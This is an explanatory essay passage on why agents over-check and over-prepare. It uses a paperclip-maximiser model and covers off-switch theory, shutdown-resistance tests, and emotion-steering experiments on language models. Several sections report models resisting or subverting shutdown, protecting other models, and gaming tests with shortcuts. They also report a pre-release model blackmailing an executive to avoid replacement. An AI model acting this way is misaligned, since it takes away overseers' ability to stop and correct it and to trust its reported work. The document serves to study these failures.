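
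### Backups

Suppose the workshop's power will be off on the day the agent has to make its next batch. The agent can hire batteries, and one working battery is enough. Each has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing and costs 0.001 of the value of success, or 1 penny on a £10 batch. With n batteries, the chance that they all fail is 0.05ⁿ.

| Battery | Chance that all fail | Value of adding it | Value if failure counts 100 times |
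|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | £9.50 | £950 |
| Second | 0.25% | 47.5p | £47.50 |
| Third | 0.0125% | 2.4p | £2.38 |
| Fourth | 0.0006% | 0.12p | 12p |
| Fifth | 0.00003% | 0.006p | 0.6p |

Three batteries are worth hiring. An agent that counts failure a hundred times as heavily hires four, and the extra one wastes less than a penny. Even at a million times the weight, it would hire only seven. So when backups are cheap and independent, dread of failure leads to little stockpiling.

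Doubt about the batteries themselves makes a bigger difference. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the manufacturer has made a bad series, in which each battery fails half the time. After several failures the agent would suspect a bad series, in which each further battery only halves the risk. An ordinary agent should now hire six batteries, and one that counts failure a hundred times as heavily should hire thirteen. The rise in the average failure rate to 9.5 per cent doesn't explain the increase, because an ordinary agent would still hire three if every battery failed independently at that rate.

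Adding batteries doesn't protect against a cause that disables them all. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a flood will reach the storeroom, the risk of failure can't fall below 1 per cent. Preventing the flood, or moving the batteries upstairs, is worth about 10 pence to the customer and about £10 to the agent with the hundredfold weight. After three or four batteries, either agent would do better to look for and remove shared causes of failure.

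An agent can't list every mishap in advance, so it may also prefer supplies that help with many of them, such as money and computing power. Bostrom expects almost any capable agent to find such resources useful. But if someone switched the agent off, everything it had stored would become useless to it at once.

### Why a pessimist stocks up early

An agent that can buy wire tomorrow has little reason to buy it today. Similarly, pedestrians are willing to go out near cars because they trust themselves to wait for the traffic lights. *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation* (Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw, 2020) suggests that anxious people have lost some of this trust in their own later actions. The paper uses the model of pessimism described earlier, in which β is the weight an agent gives to its worst possible next action. The pessimism is false because the agent always chooses the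 action that looks best when the time comes.

The researchers simulated an agent on a grid with a reward of 10 on one square and a penalty of 10 on another. An agent that trusted itself gave every square except the penalty square a positive value, even the squares beside it. With β at 0.5, negative values spread outwards from the penalty. With β at 1, they spread further, and the agent took longer detours around a danger it could have avoided at the last step.

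This fits some experiments with people. In a game where players pumped up a balloon for points and lost them if it burst, more anxious players stopped earlier, as pessimistic agents did in the simulation. In a game about a predator, more anxious players fled earlier from slow predators but not from fast ones that attacked immediately. The second result is more specific, because doubts about one's later decisions matter only when there is time to make them. However, the experiments came before the model, so it explained their results only after the fact.

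Zorowitz and colleagues' model implies that a pessimist would start stockpiling early, though they don't discuss stockpiling themselves. Suppose an agent must have spare wire on a certain day or lose a £10 batch. The shop never runs out, the price never changes, and storing the wire costs a penny a day. An agent that trusts itself buys the wire the day before. With β at 0.5 it buys nine days ahead, and with β at 0.9 it buys 44 days ahead. In the last case the customer pays 43 pence in extra storage to protect against forgetfulness the agent doesn't have.

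Correcting the false belief may not end the early buying immediately. If the agent learned its values by experience, fear has already spread to situations that come long before the danger, and removing it can take many more learning steps. The researchers suggest that this may partly explain why anxiety often returns after treatment.

In another simulation, more pessimistic agents placed less value on having a choice later, because they expected to choose badly. Such an agent would prefer a battery that switches on automatically to money it would have to spend wisely in an emergency. So a pessimist might stockpile specific safeguards and have less interest in the all-purpose resources in Bostrom's argument. The researchers also say that their model can't account for the compulsions of OCD. It explains why an agent might prepare too early, but not why it would count the same clips again.

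### When running out means termination

Stockpiling becomes more urgent if the agent must stop when its resources run out. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) analysed agents with a budget that rises and falls with their rewards. An agent whose budget reaches zero earns nothing more. Each agent's objective is to collect as much reward as possible over a fixed number of rounds, with no built-in preference for caution or risk.

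The prospect of running out of resources makes the agent cautious, because it would lose all its future rewards. But the agent can never lose more than it has, which also makes it reckless, like a company that can go bankrupt and leave its creditors to bear the rest of the loss.

In the researchers' example, an AI assistant has 10 points left in its budget of goodwill from the person it is helping, and one more answer to give.

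| Answer | Possible results | True average | Average when the assistant can lose only 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the person, but the assistant gives the extremely detailed one. If it fails, the person bears the other 90 points of the loss.

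The same assistant would ask for more detail and slowly rebuild its budget if it had little goodwill but many rounds left. If it had plenty of goodwill, it would give the moderate answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that, for a task of any fixed length, an agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the best true average, and that the budget required falls as the end approaches. An agent that stockpiled only to avoid running out would therefore have a limit to how much it needed.

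The reckless case is a serious problem if a designer hopes to make an agent careful by making it dread failure. Raising the penalty for the worst result from 100 to a million changes nothing, because the assistant still loses only 10. A heavy penalty therefore stops working just when the agent is nearly out of resources and near the end of its task. A paperclip agent down to its last few pence, for example, might try a dangerous shortcut that could burn down the workshop, since it would have no money left to pay for the damage. The designer has to reward a safe alternative instead, such as asking for more detail, and this works only if the agent has an alternative that can't lead to the disaster.

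The researchers also tested five language models on a simple gambling game. The player starts with $1 and each round either takes a certain $1 or flips a fair coin to win or lose $10. The game ends if the money runs out. With three rounds, gambling first gives a final average of $6.88, against $6.50 for playing safe first. Three models trained to reason at length (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) gambled when they had time to think, but played safe when told to think as little as possible. The other two played safe, and all five played safe when the game had ten rounds.

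The researchers intended this as an illustration and don't present it as statistical evidence. Some correct answers also came from incorrect reasoning. In the ten-round game, Gemini counted the full $10 loss, although a player with $1 can't lose that much. The models may also have been solving a puzzle about money rather than trying to stay in operation.

### How the agent scores a stop

Suppose the paperclip agent is halfway through a batch and certain to succeed unless someone switches it off. There is a 5 per cent chance that someone will. The agent could prevent this, perhaps by locking the door, at a loss of 0.01 of the value of success. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value its objective assigns to being switched off.

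| Score for a stop | Leave the door open | Lock the door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (failure) | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 (half a success) | 0.975 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 (no worse than going on) | 1.00 | 0.99 |

If being stopped counts as failure, the agent does better by locking the door to resist it. If being stopped leaves the agent no worse off than continuing, locking the door only wastes 0.01. The agent leaves the door open only if being stopped is worth at least 0.8 of a success.

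The incentive to resist interruption is much weaker once the clips are on the table. After two clean counts the risk of a fault is 0.11 per cent, and switching the agent off would at most prevent it from repairing that fault. A 5 per cent chance of a stop therefore lowers the chance of success by at most 0.05 × 0.0011 = 0.000055, far less than the agent would give up by locking the door. The agent would lock it only if failure counted about 180 times as much. If a possibly misread order adds 2 percentage points of risk, as in the earlier example, a weight of ten would be enough, provided the agent could still correct the mistake. An agent with strong dread might therefore resist a stop after finishing its work, when an ordinary maximiser would not find resistance worthwhile.

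Dread can also make an agent less resistant to interruption. If an agent is penalized for every minute of doubt, switching it off ends the penalties. Unless its objective counts the stop as a serious failure, the agent may welcome it or even press the switch itself. Designers can't predict whether a dread signal will make an agent resist or welcome shutdown without knowing what happens to the signal afterward.

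### Making the agent indifferent

In *Utility Indifference* (2010), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed making an agent indifferent to being stopped. If someone stops the agent, it receives a compensating reward equal to the value it would have expected had nobody stopped it. An agent that expected 0.998 from continuing gets 0.998 for stopping. Locking the door, which takes 0.01 off its score, could then only make it worse off.

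The compensation has to be exact, because too little may lead the agent to resist being stopped and too much gives it a reason to provoke a stop. It also has to cover any dread, so compensating the agent for the lost batch wouldn't be enough if the agent also expected a separate penalty for leaving the clips unchecked.

The main objection is that an indifferent agent has no incentive to keep its switch working. *Corrigibility* (2015), which Armstrong wrote with Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, develops this problem. If the switch breaks, the agent won't spend even a penny to mend it. If it builds a second machine to help with the clips, it has no reason to give that machine a switch. The compensation also makes the agent plan as though nobody will stop it. It may start a repair that is dangerous to leave half done, because the compensation will make up for whatever it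 loses by being stopped.

Indifference to shutdown therefore removes an agent's motive to resist but doesn't give it a motive to cooperate. That might be enough for a simple machine with a switch that other people maintain. It is probably not enough for an agent that can alter its own equipment, because the agent could disable the switch by accident while working and have no reason to repair it.

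### Letting a person decide

An agent might have its own reason to leave its off switch alone if it could learn something from a person's decision to use it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) formalised this in *The Off-Switch Game*. In the game, a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch the robot off. The person knows what they want, and the robot wants the same thing but is unsure what it is.

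Suppose the paperclip agent thinks another inspection has a 60 per cent chance of benefiting the customer by 2 pence and a 40 per cent chance of costing her 5 pence, because she needs the table. Going ahead is worth −0.8 pence on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the customer would stop it whenever she stood to lose, the agent does best to propose the inspection and let her decide, which is worth 60 per cent of 2 pence, or 1.2 pence, on average.

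In general, if U is the value of the action to the person, the argument rests on this inequality:

average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0)

The left side is the value of letting a person who always chooses correctly make the decision. The right side is the value of the robot's better option if it decides alone. The left side is larger whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

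The result of the off-switch game depends on what the agent is unsure about. If it doubts that it knows what the customer wants, it has a reason to let her stop it, whereas doubt about whether there are really 32 good clips gives it a reason to keep working. Because a paperclip maximiser with a fixed objective has only the second kind of doubt, the off-switch game offers no protection against it, and dread would strengthen its reason to keep working.

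A further objection is that an agent loses its reason to let a person decide as it becomes confident about her wishes, particularly if she sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the agent is now 99 per cent sure that the inspection would help. Going ahead is worth 1.93 pence on average. If the customer makes the wrong decision one time in twenty, letting her decide is worth 1.88 pence, so the agent goes ahead without her. This would be right if its confidence were justified, but people would most need the switch when it was not. Ryan Carey argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that this can happen if programmers give an agent a mistaken picture of what people could want. The agent may then grow confident in the wrong answer and ignore an instruction to stop.

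### Shutdown tests on language models

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, a 2025 report from Palisade Research, described tests in which language models interfered with a shutdown so that they could finish their work. Clearer instructions to allow the shutdown made OpenAI's reasoning models resist less often but didn't eliminate the resistance.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) extended the tests to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown to complete a simple task. Resistance varied greatly between models and depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey this instruction in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than in the user's message. The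 models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

In reply to the first report, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. It stopped resisting shutdown when the instructions explicitly put accepting shutdown ahead of the task. For this model, at least, unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a wish to survive. They may explain less of it for the OpenAI models, which sometimes resisted despite clearer instructions.

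But the paperclip agent doesn't want to survive for its own sake either, and it still has a reason to resist interruption. In the table's terms, the clearer instruction changes the score for being interrupted. It is reassuring that a sentence can do this, but designers would have to remember to include it, and a model might treat interruption as failure whenever they forgot.

Fortune (2026) reported a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew that other models were present. Finishing a task is a less obvious motive here. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human patterns of protecting others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither conjecture involves anxiety about failing.

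The shutdown tests don't reveal a dread signal, because a model that gave too much priority to "complete the task" would behave the same way. Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying how sure a model is that its work is correct, while keeping the instructions and the amount of unfinished work the same. If the remaining risk of failure causes the resistance, models should resist shutdown more when they are less sure.

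## What has been observed in artificial agents

The shutdown tests did not establish whether a model resists because it is unsure of its work. Researchers can study this more directly by building an agent from scratch, adding a penalty for danger or doubt to its reward, and observing what it learns to do. Prasad did this for seven human disorders, including anxiety and compulsive checking.

### A penalty for danger in view

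Prasad's agents moved around small grid worlds. Each saw a seven-by-seven patch of squares and could turn left, turn right or move forward. The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that changes an agent's behaviour only a little at each update. One part of the agent chose actions and another, the critic, predicted future reward. Prasad also gave the critic six "appraisals", running measurements based on psychological theories of emotion. They include how close the goal is, how decided the agent is about its next move and how much of the known danger is out of sight.

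Prasad trained ten agents for most settings and thirty for each anxiety setting, each from a different random start. Every agent then played 40 test episodes. Prasad chose the main measure for each disorder before running the experiments, so the results couldn't influence the choice.

The anxiety penalty works like this:

reward = r − w × (share of the known threats in view)

Here r is the ordinary reward and w is the strength of the penalty. The agent could choose between the valuable goal beyond the corridor of lava and a safe one that was equally far away but worth only 15 per cent as much.

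Choices of the valuable goal fell from 73 per cent to zero as the penalty grew. Most of the fall came at small penalties, with the rate down to 43 per cent at w = 0.01 and 20 per cent at w = 0.03. The 73 per cent baseline is somewhat uncertain, because agents that had the appraisals but no penalty chose the valuable goal only 53 per cent of the time, but a fall from 53 per cent to zero is still large. The agents still reached a goal, so they hadn't simply become incompetent.

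These agents chose correctly by their own reward. If the valuable goal is worth 1 and the safe one 0.15, three steps with all the lava in view incur a penalty of 0.9 at the strongest setting, which is more than the difference between the two goals. But the designer would consider the agents badly over-insured, because they gave up 85 per cent of the reward to avoid a corridor in which agents without the penalty practically never died.

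Prasad also tested whether any penalty of the same size would have made the agents avoid the corridor. Shuffling the danger readings meant that the agents were penalised as much as before but at the wrong moments, and they then avoided the corridor no more than 20 per cent of the time. The avoidance therefore depended on a penalty that tracked the danger. In a three-dimensional world the penalty had no effect, because ordinary agents already took the safe route every time.

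This penalty applies while lava is in view and stops when the agent turns away, whether or not the agent is any safer. The agent can lower it by keeping its distance or by not looking, but is not rewarded for checking. Prasad found that each disorder's reward term had almost no effect on the measures for the other disorders, so the anxiety penalty produced avoidance and no noticeable checking.

### Paying an agent to check

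Prasad's first attempt at compulsive checking was the penalty for low certainty that made agents check less. The definition of certainty simplifies to

certainty = 1 / (1 + H)

H is the entropy of the agent's next move, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. An agent that turns left, turns right and moves forward equally often has a certainty of 0.48, while one that moves forward 98 times in 100 has about 0.90. The formula does not include the agent's belief about whether it will succeed. The agent can avoid the penalty by acting decisively, and Prasad's explanation is that rewarding decisiveness discourages checking again.

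Next, Prasad gave the agent a fixed bonus each time it returned to a checkpoint. The agent ignored bonuses below a certain size and did its task as usual. With any larger bonus, it returned to the checkpoint endlessly and never finished the task. No bonus size produced behavior in between. The simulated cyclist that rode in circles had the same problem.

The version that worked halved the bonus at every visit:

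bonus for a return = b × 0.5ᵏ

where k is the number of earlier returns in that episode. However often the agent goes back, the bonuses can't add up to more than 2b. In a world where the agent had to pass through a gap in the lava, the checking rate was 0.00, 0.16, 0.26 and 0.29 as b rose from 0.1 to 0.6. It reached 0.36 in the world with the two goals. Agents kept finishing the task until the largest bonus.

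Prasad takes the halving from Rachman's theory of compulsive checking, but it doesn't fit the theory well, because Rachman was explaining why people can't stop checking and the halving made the agents stop. The checkpoint also gave the agent no information about its goal, so the experiment shows only that an agent will learn to return to a checkpoint if the designer rewards it for doing so. That is useful for understanding a reward for relief, which would work in much the same way, but it doesn't show that dread would lead an agent to check in the first place.

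### Removing the penalty or the bonus

Prasad then trained the most severely affected agents further, either keeping the bonus or removing it. Checking stayed at 0.23 in agents that still received the bonus and disappeared in the rest.

Avoidance was more persistent. Without the anxiety penalty, agents chose the valuable goal an average of 20 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 39 percentage points. There were only five agents, and these figures would result if one changed completely and the other four did not change at all. An agent that always takes the safe route keeps being rewarded for it and never learns that the corridor no longer carries a penalty.

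Offering a reward for taking the feared route also failed because the agents never went there to collect it. Penalising the safe route worked. Prasad gradually reduced the penalty to zero, in a rough imitation of exposure with response prevention, and afterwards the agents chose the valuable goal 93 per cent of the time.

If this carries over to other agents, switching off a dread signal would end the checking an agent does to relieve dread, but it might leave learned precautions in place. A paperclip agent that had learned to lock the door might keep locking it, because as long as the door is locked, the agent can't find out that nobody was coming.

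The result may well not carry over to other settings. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Prasad describes the disorders as computational analogies that nobody has validated against human or animal behaviour. The main text lists five training runs per condition for the three-dimensional world, but the supplement lists three. Prasad did not test the checking bonus in that world.

### How often reasoning models recheck

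Reasoning models, language models trained to write out long working before they answer, recheck their results a great deal even without a reward for each check. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. They collected solutions to competition mathematics problems from four open models, all much smaller than today's leading systems, and split each solution into steps. GPT-5 then identified the reflective steps, those in which the model explicitly commented on its own reasoning, for example by writing that it should check something. It sorted these into rethinks, which change the approach, and rechecks, which verify a result the model already has.

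Reflective steps often made up about a third of a solution or more. In Qwen3-8B, the model the researchers report most fully, 40 to 58 per cent of these steps were rechecks, and 85 to 95 per cent of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result. When Long and colleagues gathered 10,000 rechecks from another set of competition problems, only about 70 per cent did so.

A check can be worthwhile even when it finds nothing. The first count of a new batch of paperclips, for example, is worth 90 pence even though it finds no fault 91 per cent of the time. The value of rechecks depends on how much accuracy they add for the effort they use. Long and colleagues tested this by interrupting the model's rechecks with a sentence telling it to move on. In one condition they blocked every recheck they detected. In the other they blocked a recheck only if more than 80 per cent of the 30 most similar past rechecks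 had been unnecessary.

| Model | Accuracy with every recheck blocked | Length | Accuracy with selected rechecks blocked | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.4 points | −11% | +0.5 points | −9% |
| DeepSeek-7B | −2.5 points | −11% | −0.9 points | −8% |
| QwQ-32B | −1.7 points | −13% | +0.6 points | −9% |

The rechecks therefore helped, but inefficiently. For Qwen3-8B they used about 1,300 tokens per problem (a token is a word or part of one) and added 1.4 correct answers per hundred problems. That is roughly 93,000 tokens for each additional correct answer, compared with about 14,000 for the average correct answer. This might be worthwhile for someone who badly needed the right answer, but it would be over-insurance for someone who wanted quick help with homework.

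Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The paper's averages don't match its scores for the individual problem sets. The abstract also attributes a 20.3 per cent saving to selective blocking, but the results show that saving only for blocking everything.

*First Try Matters* (2025) found that most of the reflection models do after first reaching an answer leaves that answer unchanged. It counts repeating a wrong answer as confirmation, which is fair, because a check that misses a fault is no more useful than a check on work that had none. According to figures that Long and colleagues reproduce from the same research, stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer reduced token use by 30 per cent and accuracy by 3.8 points.

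Extra checking can also make the result worse. *APR* (2026) describes a small model that kept producing redundant text until it reached its token limit, so it never gave the final answer. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) warns that on multiple-choice questions, verification can replace a short correct answer with a plausible wrong one.

The closest case to an endless loop came when Long and colleagues tried to stop a model's checking by inserting a sentence. After a weak sentence, such as "No need to check", the model sometimes started checking again, which triggered the same sentence, and the cycle repeated. A firmer sentence that declared the matter closed and moved on to the next step usually worked. They suggest that words like "wait" and "maybe" lead a model back into unresolved doubt. To prevent loops, they also switched off their detector for three steps after each interruption,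 so the interruptions themselves probably caused part of the problem.

### Coding agents that review their own work

Coding agents are a better comparison with the paperclip agent because they produce something they can inspect, test and repair. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems that users reported in open-source software. The agent writes a patch (a change to the code), which counts as a solution if it passes the benchmark's own tests.

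*EGSS* (2026) analysed 500 runs. In 440 of them, the agent wrote and ran its own tests and used the results to improve its patch, but in 157 of those 440 (36 per cent) the patch still failed. The paper calls this "self-deceptive debugging". An agent that has misunderstood the problem will probably write tests with the same misunderstanding, and its patch will pass them all. This is also why no count of the paperclips revealed that the order had been misread. The agent might have failed even more often without testing, so the figures don't show that testing was useless.

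In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), agents repeatedly audited their own patches, and 78 to 85 per cent of the audits led to no change in the code. Many of the unchanged patches were probably faulty, because eight attempts with different opening instructions together solved only 305 of the 500 problems.

The same paper uses a stricter kind of test. The agent runs it on the patched code and then on the original, and gets no credit if the test passes both times, because a test that also passes on the broken code can't show that the patch repaired anything.

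Whether reviewing helps at all seems to depend on what the second look adds:

| Kind of review | Model | Change in problems solved, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three rounds of self-review | GPT-5 mini | −7 |
| Up to three rounds of self-review | MiniMax M2.5 | −9 |
| Independent verification of the patch | GPT-5 mini | +35 |
| Independent verification of the patch | MiniMax M2.5 | +18 |

These results come from *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026). The paper reports only one run per setting, so a loss of seven or nine problems could be chance. The researchers also designed the independent verification themselves and had reason to tune it carefully. Still, the gap between the two kinds of review is much larger than the losses, and it fits the earlier argument that a different check can find errors that repeating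 the same check misses.

Self-review can do slightly better if the agent follows a procedure. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), a second pass examined the assumptions behind each patch without running any tests. It turned eight failures into successes and two successes into failures. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen 11 per cent of the time, so the benefit is uncertain. The checks also carried a small risk to finished work. In one of the two losses, the review removed a piece of formatting that the first patch had got right.

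### Why models check so much

Training is probably the main reason for this rechecking. Long and colleagues say that language models reflect occasionally before reinforcement learning and much more often after it, because the training rewards success at the task. If the reward depends only on a correct final answer, with no penalty for extra text, the model has the same incentive as Bostrom's paperclip agent. Any recheck that makes a correct answer more likely is worth making, even if rechecking uses 93,000 of the user's tokens for each extra correct answer.

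Training that directly rewarded length could also produce long solutions. But it would reward any kind of padding, such as trying new methods or repeating the question, so it doesn't explain why so much of the extra text is rechecking. Such a reward also isn't needed, because the lack of a length penalty is enough to produce long solutions.

It is harder to tell whether models recheck because they are unsure. If they did, one would expect more checking on hard problems. Long and colleagues treat rechecks as a sign of uncertainty, yet they found the largest share of reflective steps on MATH500, a problem set easier than the AIME competition problems they also used. *First Try Matters* found a similar pattern.

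Checking may take up a larger share of the solution on easy problems partly because those problems take fewer steps to solve. For Qwen3-8B, blocking every recheck saved about 1,000 tokens per problem on MATH500 and between 1,400 and 1,900 on the two harder AIME sets. By that measure, the model checked more on harder problems, but the amount of checking grew much less than the total length of its solutions.

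The model may also misjudge how useful its checks are. A person who has taken hundreds of simple derivatives knows that a second look rarely finds anything, but the model has no such record to use while it works. The selective method of Long and colleagues provides one, and models using it wrote less with little or no loss of accuracy. The models here resemble the agent with a mistaken estimate of risk, which evidence can correct, more than the agent that puts a heavy weight on failure.

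*The First Impression Problem* (2025) proposes another trigger, an internal bias towards a particular answer. One of its test questions is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", with an instruction to answer directly. If a model's quick guess differs from the answer it later works out, it may go over its reasoning again to reconcile the two. The paper identifies reflection by keywords such as "Wait" and "But". This method is simple and easy to repeat, though "but" has many other uses in a mathematical argument.

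None of these explanations requires a dread signal, but the experiments don't rule one out because they kept the stakes the same throughout. A dread signal that weighted failure heavily should make a model recheck more when a mistake would be more serious, even if the problem was no harder. To test this, one could tell a model that its sum was for a pocket-money budget in half of the trials and for a drug dose in the other half. A sensible agent should also check the drug dose more carefully, so checking that continued long after the higher stakes stopped justifying it would be stronger evidence of a dread signal.

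### Emotion patterns under threat of failure

Researchers can also look inside a model for something that acts like dread. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then recorded its internal activity as it read the stories back to find the pattern for each emotion. The patterns responded to more than emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger as the stated dose rose to dangerous levels, although nothing else in the message changed.

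The pattern for "desperate" behaved somewhat like a dread signal. In one test, the model had to write a program to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. The pattern was weak during the first attempt, rose after each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating. The model then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that worked for those lists but not for lists in general. The pattern subsided once the tests passed. It also appeared during a long coding session when the model noticed that it was using up its token budget.

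Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model cheat more often, while strengthening "calm" made it cheat less. In some cases, the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical even as the "desperate" pattern made it more likely to cheat, so someone reading the text would have seen no sign of the pattern.

In a second test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of trials. Strengthening "desperate" raised that rate and strengthening "calm" lowered it. Anthropic says the released version rarely behaves this way.

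Weakening the pattern for "nervous" also increased blackmail. The researchers suggest that this removed some of the model's hesitation. Two patterns that both sound like anxiety had opposite effects on behavior, so it is risky to predict what a model would do just from the word "anxious". A designer who removed nervousness to prevent over-insurance might get a more reckless agent.

These experiments come closer to dread of failure than the counts of rechecking do, but they measured cheating and blackmail rather than repeated checking. The coding tasks had no honest solution, so more checking would not have helped. The paperclip agent would be doing the equivalent if it ran out of wire at 31 clips and made the last one from painted string. A better test of whether such patterns cause over-insurance would be to strengthen "afraid" or "nervous" after a model had finished an ordinary task correctly,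 then count how often it went back to check.

The patterns also seem too short-lived to keep an agent checking for hours. A dread signal would have to persist, or at least return whenever the agent thought about the unresolved risk. Anthropic describes the patterns as mostly local, meaning they reflect the emotion most relevant to the text the model is producing. While the model writes a story, for example, they can follow a character's feelings, then return to reflecting the assistant's situation when the story ends.

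Goldenberg raises the related objection that the patterns change what the model produces, but an emotion in people also changes their attention, motivation and how quickly they decide. If Goldenberg is right, the patterns found so far don't hold attention in the way that, in Byrnes's account, makes it hard for an anxious agent to stop thinking about what worries it.

Even small models can contain such a pattern. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) tested nine open models, the smallest of which was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In every model, pushing it towards "desperate" increased the corresponding internal activity. The increase ranged from 32 to 5,767, but the paper attributes most of the variation between models to differences in how their activity is distributed, so larger numbers don't mean stronger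 emotions. GPT-2 can hardly plan, let alone worry about whether a plan has failed. Finding a representation of desperation in a model is therefore weak evidence of dread unless the representation also changes what the model does when it may be failing. The Claude experiments provide some evidence of such a change.

An agent's motives are even harder to establish without an experiment designed to test them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the July hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They found that the OpenAI agents involved seemed to act mainly to learn how an evaluation would score them. This doesn't establish anxiety, because any agent trying to get a high score can use information about the scorer, whether it expects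 to succeed or fail. Signs of dread would be the agents investigating the scorer more as they judged failure more likely, and repeatedly returning to it after they had learned what they needed.

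## What makes an agent stop checking and preparing

A designer can give an agent a stopping rule without knowing whether it rechecks out of dread or habit. But most proposed rules were meant for pure maximisers, and some fail if the agent also has a dread signal.

### Prices and budgets

The simplest rule is to charge the agent for what it uses. At 2 pence a count, the paperclip agent stops after two counts, and weighting failure a hundred times as heavily adds only two more. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* (2013), a post on the forum LessWrong about Bostrom's footnote, proposed a charge of this kind and added that it must also apply to any other agents the first one gets to work for it.

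Suppose the agent pays 2 pence for each count it makes itself, but can also pay 2 pence once to start a second program whose counts cost the agent nothing. Making two counts itself would save an average of 99 pence on a new batch and cost about 4 pence. The second program costs 2 pence and eventually removes the whole £1 of risk, so the agent starts it and stops work. The program never finishes, and the customer pays for its electricity.

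The same happens with anything else the price leaves out. An agent that pays for electricity but not for the customer's time will call her too often. Another commenter imagined a machine that finds using up resources unpleasant, and suggested that it might try to get rid of that feeling.

A budget limits how much the agent can spend on checking, instead of putting a price on each check. One reader of the puzzle would tell the agent to make 32 paperclips with the highest confidence it can reach using a fixed amount of resources. With 20 pence to spend on checking, the agent counts the paperclips ten times because leftover money is worth nothing to it, even though the last eight counts cost 16 pence and save about a penny.

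A budget therefore wastes more than a correct price does on an ordinary batch, but it limits spending however much the agent dreads failure. An agent that gave failure a hundred times its proper weight would have paid £50 for a dehumidifier or almost £20 for a phone call about the order, but a budget of 20 pence rules out both. The designer has to choose the amount well, since a budget of a penny wouldn't pay for even one count.

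### Stopping at 99 per cent

A designer could instead tell the agent to stop once it is 99 per cent sure of success. After one clean count of a new batch, the agent is 98.9 per cent sure, so it counts again, reaches 99.89 per cent and stops.

*A Little Puzzle about Termination* raises an apparent problem with letting an agent stop once it is 99 per cent sure that it has 32 good clips. The agent can't be certain that it is 99 per cent sure, any more than it can be certain that it has the clips. It might therefore check its own confidence, then check that check, and so on without end.

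According to the post, the agent only has to be 99 per cent sure to stop, and it doesn't have to know that it is. If its program contains an instruction to halt when the estimate passes 99 per cent, it halts then, just as a thermostat turns off the heating at 20 degrees without knowing the temperature of the room.

Probability theory also removes much of the regress. Suppose the agent is 95 per cent sure that its counts have no blind spot, in which case the chance of success is 99.89 per cent. Otherwise it is 97.8 per cent. The overall chance is then

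0.95 × 99.89% + 0.05 × 97.8% ≈ 99.8%

The estimate now includes the agent's doubt about it, and the agent can still stop. One commenter preferred a stricter rule limiting how much of the agent's belief can lie below the threshold. If the limit were 1 per cent, this agent would have to investigate the possible blind spot, because 5 per cent of its belief lies below the threshold of 99 per cent.

However, some thresholds can't be met. If the agent may have misread the order, counting can never make it more than about 97.8 per cent sure. An agent that must be 99 per cent sure and can't contact the customer will count forever, even though it has an explicit stopping rule. An exaggerated estimate of risk could have the same effect.

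It also matters whether the designer puts the threshold in a separate instruction to halt or in the goal itself. A commenter on the puzzle thought that an instruction to halt would work in a simple program that didn't know about it. A program that knew might try to work around it, and one that could rewrite itself would probably remove it if its goal was still the highest possible chance of success. Making 99 per cent confidence the goal avoids this conflict, but gives the agent a reason to care about its confidence rather than the clips, so it might avoid learning anything that could lower that confidence.

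### Why "good enough" may not stay that way

Economists call an agent that settles for a good enough result a satisficer. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes one that values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine. It is content once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten clips, because the expected number of clips is then nine.

A satisficer has to be content with a level of expected success, so it differs from an agent that wants at least nine paperclips. As one reader observed, an agent that counts reaching a target as success and anything less as failure is maximising its probability of reaching the target. It would check forever, like Bostrom's agent.

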